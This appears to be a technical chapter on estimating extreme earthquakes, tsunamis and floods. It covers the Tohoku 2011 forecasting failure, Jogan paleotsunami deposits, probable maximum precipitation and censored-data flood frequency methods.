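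The data were weak because seismologists have only had recordings that can reliably measure a magnitude 9 earthquake since about 1950. If a subduction zone produces one every 500 years on average, 60 years of recordings will probably miss it, like the harbour gauge in the earlier tsunami example. Most zones capable of a magnitude 9 would therefore have looked incapable of one, and with so few examples, a pattern could easily appear by chance.

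The pattern failed in December 2004, when an earthquake of about magnitude 9.2 struck off Sumatra, where the theory allowed a maximum of about 8. When Stein and Okal (2007) reanalysed the comparison with better measurements of plate motion and geological estimates of older earthquakes, the correlation disappeared. The review *The occurrence and hazards of great subduction zone earthquakes* (2022) treats the age and speed hypotheses as refuted but still examines other properties that might affect where great earthquakes occur.

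McCaffrey (2008) also estimated how often each zone could produce a magnitude 9. Kagan and Jackson give the calculation for Japan. A rupture along 654 kilometres of the trench would slip about 16 metres on average. The plates converge at 62 to 81 millimetres a year, so they need about 230 years to build up that much slip. McCaffrey assumed that the largest earthquakes account for 43% of the total moment and smaller ones for the rest, which lengthens the interval to about 530 years. The calculation treats the boundary as fully locked. If half the movement happened as creep, without earthquakes, the interval would double.

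The main question was therefore how much the plates were creeping. Kanamori and colleagues had found in 2006 that earthquakes off Miyagi and to the south accounted for only about a quarter of the plates' convergence. The plates converge at roughly 80 millimetres a year, so the other three quarters would add up to 12 metres in two centuries. Either the plates were creeping past each other, or they were storing strain for an earthquake much larger than any in the recent record. Satellite positioning increasingly pointed to stored strain, but Lacassin and Lavelle (2015) found in *The Crisis of a Paradigm* that seismologists at best presented a future great earthquake as one of several interpretations, and that the official hazard estimates did not include it.

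### What broke in 2011, and whether it was a surprise

On 11 March 2011 the boundary ruptured over an area of more than about 400 by 200 kilometres, according to the Earthquake Research Committee's *The 2011 off the Pacific Coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (2011). The moment and rigidity used above give an average slip of about 12 metres over that area. Slip reached about 50 metres in places, including near the trench, where seismologists had thought the plates were only weakly locked. By the committee's count, six of its eight areas had moved together.

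The 99% forecast was wrong about the earthquake's size but not its timing. The rupture included the deeper area off Miyagi where earthquakes of about magnitude 7 had recurred every 37 years, and it came within the 30-year window. The official forecasts also gave an 80 to 90% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.7 near the site of the 2011 earthquake, as Synolakis and Kânoğlu report, but the committee had not evaluated a magnitude 9 earthquake.

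Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, argued in *Nature* a month later that such an earthquake was foreseeable in a general way, although its date and exact magnitude were not. Science 2.0 quotes him as saying that the initial design of the Fukushima plants "could and should" have included countermeasures. Kagan and Jackson agreed that the size need not have been a surprise, since several published estimates for subduction zones had already allowed for earthquakes of magnitude 8.5 to 9.6.

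The committee's chairman, Katsuyuki Abe, largely accepted the criticism in April 2011. "We were bound by academic paradigms," Abe told Suzuki, a reporter at the *Asahi Shimbun*. The Earthquake Research Committee's *Ten Years After the 2011 off the Pacific Coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (2021), by contrast, stated that evaluating magnitude 9 earthquakes "had not been possible" before 2011. That is true of the committee's own method, which was mainly used to assess whether past earthquakes would recur, but McCaffrey had published an alternative three years before the disaster. Geller's claim is easier to defend for the forecasts of 2009 and 2010 than for a plant designed in the 1960s, before the Sumatra earthquake, the satellite measurements and most of the geological evidence for giant earthquakes.

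Kagan and Jackson (2012), in *Long- and short-term earthquake forecasts during the Tohoku sequence*, compared two ways of estimating the corner magnitude, above which earthquakes become much rarer than the pattern of smaller ones would suggest. They used earthquakes off north-eastern Japan from 1977 to 2010, the largest of which had a magnitude of about 7.7. A statistical fit to the catalogue gave a corner magnitude of 7.8. The second method, which calculates how large the biggest earthquakes must be for the total moment released to match the moment that plate motion builds up, gave 9.3. Adding the 2011 earthquake raised the statistical estimate to almost 11 and left the other practically unchanged.

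The second method also requires assumptions about the width of the locked zone and the share of movement that goes into earthquakes. An error of a factor of two in either shifts the result by about 0.6 magnitude units. Another limitation is that Kagan and Jackson made this comparison after the disaster. But even a result of 8.7 would have been well above the official figures, and a short catalogue does not lower this estimate to the largest earthquake it contains.

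The same catalogue contains 109 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more in 34 years, or 3.2 a year. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each increase of one in magnitude, a magnitude 9 should occur about once in 490 years. Kagan and Jackson used a slightly slower decline in frequency and obtained an interval of 300 to 370 years.

Official forecasts now include such an earthquake. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *将来発生する地震の評価* (2026), a table of current probabilities, lists five earthquakes of about magnitude 9 in roughly 3,000 years, or one every 600 years on average. It puts the chance of another in the next 30 years at almost zero because the last one was so recent. If they occurred at random with the same average, the chance would be about 5%. Kagan and colleagues consider this kind of reassurance dangerous, since large earthquakes tend to cluster. The committee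 has dropped the old maximum but still assumes that these earthquakes recur regularly, which no local record is long enough to test well.

### Probable maximum precipitation

Dam engineers assume a maximum rainfall, called the probable maximum precipitation (PMP). It is traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain that is meteorologically possible over a given area and duration. They feed it into a model of the river basin to obtain the probable maximum flood, which the spillways of many high-hazard dams must be able to pass.

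The usual method starts with the largest storms on record in the region. Meteorologists scale up each storm's rainfall to the most moisture the air could plausibly have held. If a storm dropped 300 mm when the air above it contained 50 mm of water, and the highest plausible content is 65 mm, the scaled rainfall is 390 mm. They then move the storm, on paper, to the basin in question if it could have occurred there, and draw a curve over the highest values from all the storms. Moving storms lengthens the effective record, much as regional pooling does. But the method increases only the moisture and leaves each storm's efficiency at turning moisture into rain unchanged, so a more efficient storm than any on record could exceed the result.

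The dependence on past records is easier to see in a simpler, statistical method of estimating PMP. In 1961 the American hydrologist David Hershfield examined about 2,600 rain gauges and calculated how many standard deviations the highest yearly maximum at each gauge was above the average of the other yearly maximums there. The largest result was about 15, so he set PMP at the mean plus 15 standard deviations. He later replaced the single factor with values between 5 and 20, depending on the local rainfall and the duration.

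Such a maximum has a return period, even if nobody states it. For the generalised extreme value distributions with shape parameters of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 used earlier, the yearly chance of exceeding the mean by 15 standard deviations is about 1 in 400 million, 1 in 156,000 and 1 in 13,000. The same rule therefore gives a limit that is practically unreachable in one climate but close to an ordinary nuclear design target in another.

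Storms have exceeded published values of probable maximum precipitation (PMP), so those values were not true maxima. In 2024 a committee of the US National Academies proposed redefining PMP as a depth with an extremely low probability of being exceeded each year in a specified climate. It recommended improving the storm records and the existing method in the short term and, in the longer term, using large sets of detailed climate simulations to estimate the probabilities. This would replace the assumption of a known limit with the assumption that the models produce rare storms at the right rate. That rate can be checked against gauge records only for more frequent storms.

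### Deciding where to stop without a maximum

A target probability gives a designer a specific number to design for, even when events have no upper limit. Defenders of assumed maxima argue that a designer needs such a number, and that without an upper limit there is always a larger event to consider. But in the earlier example with a shape parameter of 0.1, water levels have no upper limit, and the 10,000-year level is still 9.6 metres. With target probabilities, unlike a single maximum, a regulator can also set a stricter standard for a nuclear plant than for a warehouse, and compare the cost of a higher wall with the risk it removes.

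Physical limits are usually too remote to help. Kagan and Jackson estimate that a magnitude 10 earthquake would need a rupture about 2,100 kilometres long, which would fit within the 3,000 kilometres of trench from Japan to Kamchatka. One would occur there every 9,000 or every 32,000 years, depending on how they assume the probability falls off at the largest magnitudes. A regulator with a target of 1 in 10,000 a year would include such an earthquake only in the first case, and which case is right cannot be determined from the record.

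That uncertainty is the best reason to keep a deterministic check alongside the probability estimate. Designers can ask whether the plant would survive the largest earthquake that plate motion could plausibly produce, whatever its estimated frequency. If they treat that earthquake as a scenario to test rather than a limit, they also still have a reason to plan for something worse.

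## Reading past earthquakes and tsunamis from geological deposits

Plate motion gives a rough idea of the largest earthquake a coast could experience, but to find out whether such earthquakes have happened there, researchers look for traces in the ground. A tsunami that crosses low-lying land leaves a layer of sand or mud, which can survive for thousands of years if peat grows over it. Geologists date the layer, map how far inland it reaches, and then look for an earthquake that could have flooded that area. Japanese researchers had spent more than two decades applying this method to the Jogan earthquake of 869 when the 2011 tsunami struck the same coast and provided a test of their results.

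### The chronicle and the first sand layers

Research on the Jogan earthquake began with the court chronicle *Nihon Sandai Jitsuroku*, which describes lights as bright as day, a roaring sea, water that reached a castle far from the shore, and about 1,000 people drowned. Most scholars place the castle at Tagajo, north of Sendai, but *Numerical simulation of the AD 869 Jogan tsunami in Ishinomaki and Sendai* (Satake, Namegaya and Yamaki, 2008) mentions a rival theory that puts it at Iwanuma, south of the city. The tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 killed about 22,000 and 3,000 people but, according to the same paper, were no more than a few metres high on the Sendai Plain, so the tsunami of 869 must have been much larger there.

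According to Okamura, Yoshida drew attention to the passage and to the risk of a giant tsunami around Sendai in 1906. Using the text and comparisons with modern earthquakes, seismologists estimated the earthquake's magnitude at 8.6 in 1951 and at 8.5 in 1970. But *Assessing the magnitude of the 869 Jogan tsunami using sedimentary deposits* (Sugawara, Goto and colleagues, 2012) reports that the chronicle gives no wave heights and that a later search through dozens of local legends found none.

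Physical evidence came around 1990, when Abe, Sugeno and Chigama (1990) and Minoura and Nakaya (1991) reported a sand layer in the marsh soils behind the beaches of the Sendai Plain. Abe's team detected chemical elements from sea water in it. By 2001 Minoura and colleagues had found a matching layer at Soma, in northern Fukushima prefecture, and had made the first computer model of the tsunami. Estimates from this period put the earthquake's magnitude at 8.3 to 8.5.

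Surveys multiplied after the government started a research programme on the Miyagi earthquakes in 2005. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), which includes Japan's geological survey, did much of the work. *Challenges of anticipating the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and tsunami using coastal geology* (2012) reports that geologists examined the layers beneath rice fields at 399 places along 180 kilometres of coast between 2004 and 2010.

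### Recognising and dating a tsunami layer

The best places to look for these deposits are marshes and lakes, where fine sediment builds up undisturbed. Geologists push in a coring tube or a geoslicer, a flat box that lifts out a thin slice of ground. They usually work along lines running inland, spacing the cores tens of metres to 100 metres apart. In more than 100 excavations on the Sendai Plain, the Jogan sand averaged 8 centimetres thick and was 30 centimetres at most. At one spot 1.5 kilometres from the old shoreline, Sugawara and colleagues found 8 centimetres of sand containing lumps of soil that the water had torn up. A kilometre further inland, the sand was fine and only a centimetre thick.

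Storms and rivers also deposit sand. A storm surge has less force than a tsunami and rarely carries sand as far inland. River floods are a bigger problem on the Sendai Plain, where they are more frequent than storm surges. Geologists therefore studied only ground that rivers do not flood, and relied most on layers that extended unbroken far from both the river and the sea.

Fossil diatoms, microscopic algae with silica shells, also help show where a sand layer came from, because different species live in salt, brackish and fresh water. Marine diatoms in sand between freshwater peats point to a flood from the sea, although a tsunami that crosses ponds and marshes also picks up freshwater species. Only eight of the survey areas had chemical or fossil tests, so many identifications relied mainly on the date and appearance of the sand.

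Shinozaki, Iguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of deposits from modern and ancient large tsunamis by means of environmental DNA*, tried a more direct test by analysing DNA in one-centimetre slices of a core from Suijin-numa, a small lake about 40 kilometres south of Sendai. The Jogan sand contained DNA from marine bivalves. The slice just above it looked like ordinary peat, but its DNA resembled that of the sand, so it was probably mud that had settled out of the flood water. Tsunamis and storm surges cannot be told apart by marine DNA, and the team could not rule out a storm as the source of an older layer.

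To date a layer, geologists pick plant fragments out of the peat directly below and above it and measure their radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after a plant dies. The lower fragments give the earliest possible date for the flood and the upper ones the latest, provided that no older or younger material has mixed in. The Jogan layer also has a more precise marker, the ash that the volcano Towada spread over the region in 915, 46 years after the earthquake. On much of the Sendai Plain, this ash lies just above the sand.

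### Old shorelines and sunken land

The distance from the sand to today's beach overstates how far inland the tsunami travelled, because rivers have since built the coast outwards. Geologists find the old shoreline by dating the marshes between beach ridges, the low banks of sand that form along a shore and remain behind as it advances. In 869 the shore was about 1 kilometre inland of today's on the Sendai Plain, and 1 to 1.5 kilometres inland at Ishinomaki to the north. Sand on the Sendai Plain that is 4 kilometres from the sea today was about 3 kilometres from it then.

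Diatoms in the peat also record movements of the land. If brackish or marine species replace freshwater ones directly above a tsunami layer and persist, the ground probably dropped during the earthquake and let the tide in. In northern Fukushima, Okamura's group inferred such subsidence for the Jogan earthquake and the one before it. Subsidence helps to locate the fault because, in Satake and colleagues' simulations, the coast sank only when the slip extended deep enough to reach beneath the shore, which it would not do in a shallow earthquake near the trench.

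### Simulating candidate earthquakes

The final step is to find an earthquake whose tsunami would have reached the sand deposits. Satake and colleagues tested ten earthquakes, calculating how far each would raise and lower the sea floor. They gave the sea surface the same shape and simulated three hours of the resulting waves in half-second steps. The grid spacing narrowed from about 2 kilometres in the open sea to 25 metres on land, where they had reconstructed the shoreline and beach ridges of 869. They then compared the extent of the simulated flooding with the position of the farthest inland sand along eight lines.

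| Earthquake tested | Fault length and width | Slip | Magnitude | Average flooded distance ÷ distance to the farthest sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault within the Pacific plate, seaward of the trench | 200 × 50 km | 5 m | 8.1 | 0.01 |
| Fault in Sendai Bay | 40 × 20 km | 5 m | 7.3 | 0.12 |
| Shallow plate boundary near the trench | 200 × 50 km | 5 m | 8.1 | 0.24 |
| Deeper plate boundary, two depths | 200 × 50 km | 5 m | 8.1 | 0.51 and 0.58 |
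| Deeper plate boundary, longer | 300 × 50 km | 5 m | 8.3 | 0.60 |
| Deeper plate boundary, wider, two depths | 200 × 100 km | 5 m | 8.3 | 0.77 and 0.78 |
| Deeper plate boundary, short with large slip | 100 × 100 km | 10 m | 8.3 | 0.99 |
| Deeper plate boundary, wide with 7 m of slip | 200 × 100 km | 7 m | 8.4 | 0.99 |

The last two model earthquakes fitted equally well, so the researchers needed sand from further along the coast to choose between them. A team from Tohoku University had found some at Ukedo, about 50 kilometres south of the Sendai Plain and about 6 kilometres north of the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Namegaya, Satake and Yamaki (2010), in *Numerical simulation of the AD 869 Jogan tsunami in Ishinomaki and Sendai*, used it to test the two leading models and four new ones, bringing the total to 14. With the 100-kilometre fault, the simulated water at Ukedo stopped after 0.9 kilometres,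 but the sand continued to 1.4 kilometres. Moving the fault 50 kilometres south brought the water far enough inland at Ukedo, but left it more than a kilometre short of the farthest sand on one line at Ishinomaki. Only models with 200-kilometre faults came close to the limits of the sand everywhere.

The simulations could not determine the depth of the fault's upper edge, since a depth of 15 kilometres fitted about as well as 31 kilometres. The lights in the chronicle suggest that the earthquake struck at night, when the tide may have been up to half a metre above average. Namegaya and colleagues therefore repeated the calculations with a higher sea level and found that the same models fitted best.

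The moment formula confirms the magnitude. The chosen fault had an area of 2 × 10^10 square metres and slipped 7 metres in rock with a rigidity of 4 × 10^10 pascals:

M0 = (4 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^10) × 7 = 5.6 × 10^21 newton metres

Mw = (2/3)(log10(5.6 × 10^21) − 9.1) = 8.4

Magnitude 8.4 was also the largest among the 14 models, so the comparison showed that an earthquake of that size was enough to explain the sand but could not exclude a larger one. Both papers noted that the water might have gone further than the sand, and asked for surveys to the north and south to establish the length of the fault. AIST submitted its results to the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion in spring 2010. The evaluation was almost complete in March 2011, and TEPCO had not raised the defences at Fukushima Daiichi in response to the findings.

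### How the method did in 2011

The reconstruction was right about the area at risk but underestimated the size of the earthquake. On the Sendai Plain, the 2011 tsunami reached 4 to 5 kilometres inland, close to the limit that modellers had drawn for the 869 tsunami. Allowing for the shoreline's position in 869 and for water that travelled beyond the sand deposits, Sugawara and colleagues estimate that the Jogan tsunami ran 70 to 88% as far over land as the 2011 tsunami. But the model earthquake had only about a seventh of the seismic moment of the 2011 earthquake. According to AIST's *Study on the 869 Jogan earthquake tsunami*, the model fault was about half as long and half as wide as the fault that ruptured in 2011.

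Part of the error came from assuming that the flood stopped where the sand did. Researchers could measure both limits after the 2011 tsunami. On the Sendai Plain, the water travelled 4.5 kilometres inland, but sand more than half a centimetre thick ended at 2.7 to 2.8 kilometres, or 62% of that distance. Okamura puts the gap between the two limits at 1 to 2 kilometres. Before 2011, Sugawara and colleagues had used the force needed to erode the soil to estimate that the Jogan sand reached 85% of the flooded distance. If the Jogan sand ended 3 kilometres from the old shore, a ratio of 85% would put the flood limit at 3.5 kilometres, and a ratio of 62% would put it at 4.8 kilometres.

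Neither ratio is certain for 869. The modern plain had sea walls, canals, raised roads and paved ground, which affected how far sand could travel in 2011. Elsewhere the share has varied even more, and Sugawara and colleagues cite earlier tsunamis in which sand reached anywhere from half to nearly all of the flooded distance. After the Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024, Shimada, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Sedimentological and micropaleontological characteristics of tsunami deposits*, found sand only up to 70 metres from the shore. That was 44% of the distance to the farthest debris, at 160 metres, and 20% of the distance to the water's limit in the official estimate from satellite images, at 350 metres. This tsunami was much smaller, and Shimada and colleagues suggest that walls and small bumps in the ground affect small tsunamis more. A correction measured on one coast may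 therefore be badly wrong on another.

In *Reexamination of the A.D. 869 Jogan earthquake size from tsunami deposit distribution*, Namegaya and Satake (2014) replaced the fixed ratio with a condition on the water's depth and speed. They simulated the 2011 tsunami and found that the water was about 1 metre deep and moving at about 0.6 metres a second where it left its farthest inland sand. They then required the simulated Jogan tsunami to be that deep and fast at the farthest inland Jogan sand. This raised the earthquake's minimum magnitude from 8.4 to 8.6, with a rupture at least 200 kilometres long. The required depth and speed depend on how rough they assumed the ground to be.

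The revision has large consequences for the design of a sea wall, because an increase of only 0.2 in magnitude doubles the seismic moment. If the fault stayed 200 by 100 kilometres, its slip would have to increase from 7 metres to about 12.5. In Satake and colleagues' simulations, the water level at sea rose almost in proportion to the slip, so the waves off the coast would be nearly 80% higher.

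Some researchers put the Jogan earthquake closer to the size of the 2011 one. Kusumoto (2018) places it among the magnitude 9 class earthquakes of the Japan Trench, and Risklayer's catalogue gives a preferred value of 8.8, within a range of 8.3 to 9.0. A magnitude of 9.0 on the original fault would need 50 metres of slip over the whole area, so an earthquake of that size must have ruptured a much larger area. The sand that would prove a longer rupture is missing from most of the coast to the north. Sugawara and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for the low estimate, that the 2011 earthquake was larger. The deposits support a minimum magnitude of 8.6 but do not set a maximum.

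### Every 500 years or every 1,000

The layers beneath the Jogan sand show that similar floods happened before, but researchers disagree about how often. The first studies on the Sendai Plain gave an interval of about 800 years between floods, and work published in 2008 gave 600 to 1,300 years. Okamura reports about 500 years from AIST's surveys, and *Challenges of anticipating the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and tsunami using coastal geology* gives 500 to 800 years.

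Much of the disagreement concerns a sand layer above the volcanic ash from 915. Sawai, Namegaya and colleagues (2015), in *Shorter intervals between great earthquakes near Sendai*, attribute it to a tsunami in 1454. In a conference paper, *Was the 2011 Tohoku tsunami once-a-millennium disaster in the Sendai Plain?* (2015), they report that this tsunami reached at least 1 kilometre inland. If it belongs in the same class as the Jogan tsunami of 869 and the 2011 tsunami, the last two intervals were 585 and 557 years. If it was a lesser event, the last interval was 1,142 years.

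The date could also be wrong. A tsunami also damaged the Sendai coast in 1611, and radiocarbon dating often cannot separate two events so close together. At Noda, further north, researchers had to choose between the same two tsunamis and assigned the sand to 1611. Sea-floor cores from near the Japan Trench support the shorter interval. They contain signs of giant earthquakes every 500 to 900 years over at least four millennia.

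The dispute makes little difference to the design of a nuclear plant. Even a 1,000-year tsunami is ten times more frequent than the common target of 1 in 10,000 a year, so the plant would have to withstand it at either interval.

An average interval is also a poor guide to when the next earthquake will come. Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, had earthquakes of magnitude 8.8 to 9.0 in both 1952 and 2025. *Pacific tsunami records suggest similar rupture locations of two great Kamchatka earthquakes* (Carvajal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares tide-gauge records of the two tsunamis from across the Pacific. The waves had remarkably similar shapes and arrival times, which suggests that the same part of the plate boundary broke twice in 73 years. This counts against Japan's forecast of a near-zero chance of another magnitude 9 earthquake off its north-east coast, because that forecast assumes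 regular recurrence.

### Cascadia, Hokkaido and the Indian Ocean

The Cascadia subduction zone runs more than 1,000 kilometres off the west coast of North America, from northern California to Vancouver Island. Instruments have recorded no giant earthquake there, and the region's written history begins too late to describe one. In 1987 the American geologist Brian Atwater reported marsh soils in Washington State that had suddenly dropped and been buried under tidal mud, some with a sheet of sand on top. Salt water killed cedars in some of these marshes when the ground sank, and the dead trees still stand. Their rings show they died between the growing seasons of 1699 and 1700.

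Drowned marshes and trees had shown where the earthquake happened, and documents from Japan supplied the exact date. Officials and merchants there had recorded a tsunami in January 1700, although no one had felt an earthquake beforehand. In 1996 Kenji Satake and colleagues worked back from the tsunami's arrival time and concluded that the earthquake had struck Cascadia at about nine in the evening on 26 January. The height of the waves in Japan pointed to a magnitude of about 9.

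Longer records show that the earthquake of 1700 was one of many. Large earthquakes have recurred in Cascadia about every 500 to 600 years over some 8,000 years, according to *Role of plate convergence rate in shaping earthquake recurrence in subduction zones*. Some of the longest records come from turbidites, layers of sediment that underwater landslides leave on the deep sea floor. To use them, geologists must show that an earthquake set off the slides and that distant layers formed at the same time. For *Widespread abyssal turbidites record megathrust earthquake-triggered landslides* (2026), Hill, Watt and colleagues mapped and cored the sea floor off southern Cascadia with underwater vehicles. They traced turbidites to landslides on the lower slope and matched them to the known history of great earthquakes. Nava's *New research reveals how mega-earthquakes alter the seafloor in the Pacific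 Northwest* (December 2026) reports that scientists have also identified distinctive marks of recent earthquake movement on the sea floor.

Official forecasts for the Kuril Trench, off Hokkaido, once relied on documents from the 19th century onwards and on modern instruments, so they did not account for the giant earthquake of the 17th century. According to *Scour ponds from unusually large tsunamis on a beach-ridge plain in eastern Hokkaido*, the previous great tsunami struck in the 13th or 14th century. Diatoms show that the land had been sinking before the 17th-century earthquake and rose by more than 1.5 metres after it. Simulations required several fault segments to break together. However, *Understanding paleo-earthquakes in the Kuril Trench based on Late-Holocene tsunami deposits* describes the 17th-century tsunami's extent along the coast as uncertain, and estimates of the earthquake's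 size depend partly on that extent.

Researchers gathered much of the geological evidence from the Indian Ocean after the 2004 tsunami, too late for it to serve as a warning. *Tsunami records of the last 8000 years in the Andaman Island, India* (Malik, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) reports sand sheets in southern Andaman Island from as many as seven tsunamis. Three probably match known tsunamis in 1679, 1762 and 1881, and the most recent is from 2004. The paper lists none between about 1780 BCE and 1300 CE, and part of that gap is unexplained.

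A coastal cave close to the fault that broke in 2004 holds a detailed record of tsunamis between about 7,400 and 2,900 years ago. *Highly variable recurrence of tsunamis* describes a cluster of four sand beds there after a long gap. Sediments in Sri Lanka and the Maldives do not show the cluster, but they do record tsunamis during the gap, possibly from other faults. A forecast based on the average rate in the cave would have overestimated the risk during the gap and underestimated it during the cluster.

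### Layers that are missing

A tsunami can flood a coast without leaving a trace that geologists can find. Before 2011, surveys identified sand from the Jogan tsunami throughout the plains of Sendai Bay and at several places in northern and central Fukushima. They did not identify it in 14 other areas, mostly on the rocky Sanriku coast to the north and on the cliffs further south. According to Sugawara and colleagues, only five of these areas had sediment of the right age with no sand layer in it. In the other nine, the sediment was missing or disturbed, or researchers could not reliably trace or date a possible layer.

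Rocky coasts have little low ground where sand can settle, and erosion, rivers and farming disturb the deposits that do form. At four of the six marsh, rice-field and lagoon sites surveyed on the Sanriku coast by 2007, sediment from around 869 was missing or out of order. One of the four was at Rikuzentakata, where official reports nevertheless concluded that the 869 Jogan tsunami had not reached the excavation site, which the 2011 tsunami flooded. After 2011, geologists found two possible Jogan deposits on the Sanriku coast, made mainly of gravel. The volcanic ash from 915 that clearly marks the layer near Sendai is absent on the Sanriku coast, and *Challenges of anticipating the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and tsunami using coastal geology* gives this as one reason its researchers had not considered a longer rupture.

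A single core without a tsunami layer is weak evidence that no tsunami reached the coast. Suppose that a large tsunami leaves a recognisable layer at 3 in 10 sites on a rocky coast, and that a geologist starts with even odds on whether the tsunami reached that coast. Finding no layer at one site lowers the probability from 50% to 41%. Finding none at five independent sites would lower it to 14%, but sites on the same coast often lack sand for the same reason, so five of them are weaker evidence than that. If the sediment from the period is missing altogether, the probability stays at 50%.

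Missing layers make tsunamis look rarer and smaller than they were, while storm deposits mistaken for tsunami deposits have the opposite effect. New methods are starting to recover some of the lost events. The University of Tokyo's *Underwater record of "hidden" disasters discovered* (November 2026) reports that detailed radiocarbon dating revealed disturbances in a core from the Kumano Sea, south of central Japan. According to Wanjek's *Japan's Earthquake History Has Been Hiding in Plain Mud* (2026), the researchers found seven previously unrecognised layers in ordinary-looking mud, several of which appear to match documented earthquakes of the past six centuries. Shinozaki and colleagues hope that DNA will similarly reveal flooding beyond the last visible sand, which would replace some minimum magnitudes with better estimates.

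Where there are no sand deposits, corals can still record movements of the land, because they stop growing upwards at the low-tide level. *Evidence of megathrust earthquakes and seismic supercycles in subtropical Japan* (2026) used fossil corals on Ishigaki island, near the southern end of the Japanese archipelago. Satellite measurements on land had suggested that the plates there were only weakly locked. The corals show that the land rose repeatedly in two periods, 5,000 to 4,000 and 3,000 to 2,000 years ago. Clusters of giant earthquakes, recurring at intervals of more than 2,000 years, could explain this.

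## Adding historical and geological events to the statistics

Old documents and deposits rarely give an event's exact size, but an analyst can still use the event in a frequency estimate. The analyst needs a rough range for the event's size, the length of the period the evidence covers, and the smallest size at which any other event in that period would have left a trace.

### Censored data and perception thresholds

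Statisticians call an observation censored if they know only that it lies above, below or between certain values. The perception threshold is the size above which an event would have left a trace. *Historical and Paleoflood Analyses for Probabilistic Flood-Hazard Assessments* (Harden, Ryberg and colleagues, 2021), a guide that the US Geological Survey (USGS) prepared with the nuclear regulator, gives the example of a cave high in a valley wall. Only a flood that reaches the cave can leave sediment in it, so every year without a layer is a censored observation, known only to have had no flood that high. The threshold can change over time, since the cave may cover thousands of years, marks on a bridge the past century, and a gauge, with a threshold of zero, the past few decades.

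The likelihood is the probability of all this evidence under a given set of parameters. If G is the distribution of yearly maxima, such as the generalised extreme value distribution used earlier, and g is its density, the likelihood is:

L = g(x₁) × … × g(xₙ) × [G(b₁) − G(a₁)] × … × [G(bₖ) − G(aₖ)] × G(T)^(h − k)

The g terms cover the n measured years. Each difference in brackets covers an old flood whose height lay between a and b. The last term covers the remaining years of an earlier h-year period, in which the water stayed below the perception threshold T. If the threshold changed during that period, each part has its own term. *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments* (2021) applies this kind of likelihood to Pueblo Dam in Colorado and extends it to allow for errors in the size and age of old floods.

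### One old flood and 50 years of measurements

The earlier site has a location parameter of 2 metres and a scale parameter of 0.5 metres. If 50 years of measurements give a shape parameter of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.15, the estimated 1,000-year level is 7.0 metres. Changing the shape parameter by two standard errors either way gives a range from 3.9 to 20.6 metres.

Now suppose that records from a mill cover the 450 years before the gauge. One flood in that time rose above the doorstep, at 5 metres, but did not reach the windowsill, at 5.5 metres. No other flood reached the doorstep, before or after the gauge was installed, so this was the largest flood in 500 years. The mill records multiply the likelihood by [G(5.5) − G(5)] × G(5)^449.

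| Shape parameter | 1,000-year level | Yearly chance of a flood between 5 and 5.5 m | Chance that 449 years stay below 5 m | Product, relative to a shape of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4.5 m | 1 in 10,100 | 95% | 0.18 |
| 0 | 5.5 m | 1 in 640 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 7.0 m | 1 in 244 | 1.7% | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 9.5 m | 1 in 148 | 0.02% | 0.002 |

A shape of 0.2 makes the flood more likely, but it makes the 449 quiet years almost impossible. Combining this evidence with the measurements lowers the best estimate of the shape to about 0 and its standard error to 0.05. The 1,000-year level falls to about 5.5 metres, with a range from 4.5 to 7.0 metres. This calculation keeps the location and scale fixed, so its range is somewhat narrower than a full fit would give.

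A larger flood would have had the opposite effect. If the water had reached between 9 and 10 metres, and no other flood in the 500 years had reached 9, the estimate would have risen to a little over 9, with a range from about 6 to 16 metres.

The exact height of the old flood matters less than the number of floods that crossed the doorstep. If the mill's records showed only that one flood had crossed it, without mentioning the windowsill, the estimate would be 5.6 metres and the range about as narrow. In *A comprehensive uncertainty framework for historical flood frequency analysis*, Lucas, Renard and Le Coz (2024) also found that old floods in a real 500-year history made the estimates more precise, even when they used only the number of floods that had passed the threshold.

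### Sediments, flood marks and tree scars

Paleoflood hydrology is the reconstruction of past floods from geological or botanical evidence. The best-known evidence is slackwater sediment, the fine sand and silt that settle where a flood's current slows, as in caves, sheltered alcoves and the mouths of tributaries. Geologists separate one flood's layer from the next by looking for buried soils, fallen pieces of cave roof or sediment from a side stream. They date the layers with radiocarbon or with luminescence, which shows when the grains were last exposed to light. The water rose at least as high as the layer it left.

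Ice or driftwood carried by a flood can scar a tree trunk, and the growth rings can date the scar to the exact year. People have also cut flood heights into walls or remembered them. At Lees Ferry, Arizona, resident Jerry Johnson recalled wading out to rescue a cat from an apple tree during the Colorado River flood of 1884. An engineer later surveyed the water level Johnson remembered on the trunk.

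Hydrologists then have to convert the height into a flow, using the shape, slope and roughness of the channel. In some models, a 50% error in roughness causes a 40% error in the peak flow. Harden and colleagues recount that a 1925 estimate based on the apple tree put the flow at up to 7,100 cubic metres a second. Engineers raised the figure to 8,500 in 1938 after revising another flood, and a reassessment in 2003 lowered it to about 5,900, give or take 850.

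Some evidence shows only that no flood reached a certain height. If a soft layer of volcanic ash still lies on a ledge above a river, no flood has washed over the ledge since the eruption. Hydrologists call this a non-exceedance bound.

### Bulletin 17C

*Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency*, by England, Cohn and colleagues, is the US federal guideline for flood frequency, known as Bulletin 17C. Federal agencies are expected to use it in planning, according to USGS's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*, which gives its date as 2018. The previous version generally required analysts to enter each yearly peak as a single number. They can now enter a range, and the confidence intervals account for historical and geological evidence.

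Bulletin 17C fits a log-Pearson Type III distribution to the yearly peaks, using the mean, variance and skew of their logarithms. An analyst can calculate these moments directly from a complete gauge record, but a censored year, such as one known only to have stayed below a threshold, has no value to average. In the expected moments algorithm, the analyst starts with a trial distribution and uses it to work out what each censored year would contribute to the moments on average, given its known limits. The analyst then combines these contributions with the measured values to get new moments and a new distribution, and repeats the steps until the distribution stops changing.

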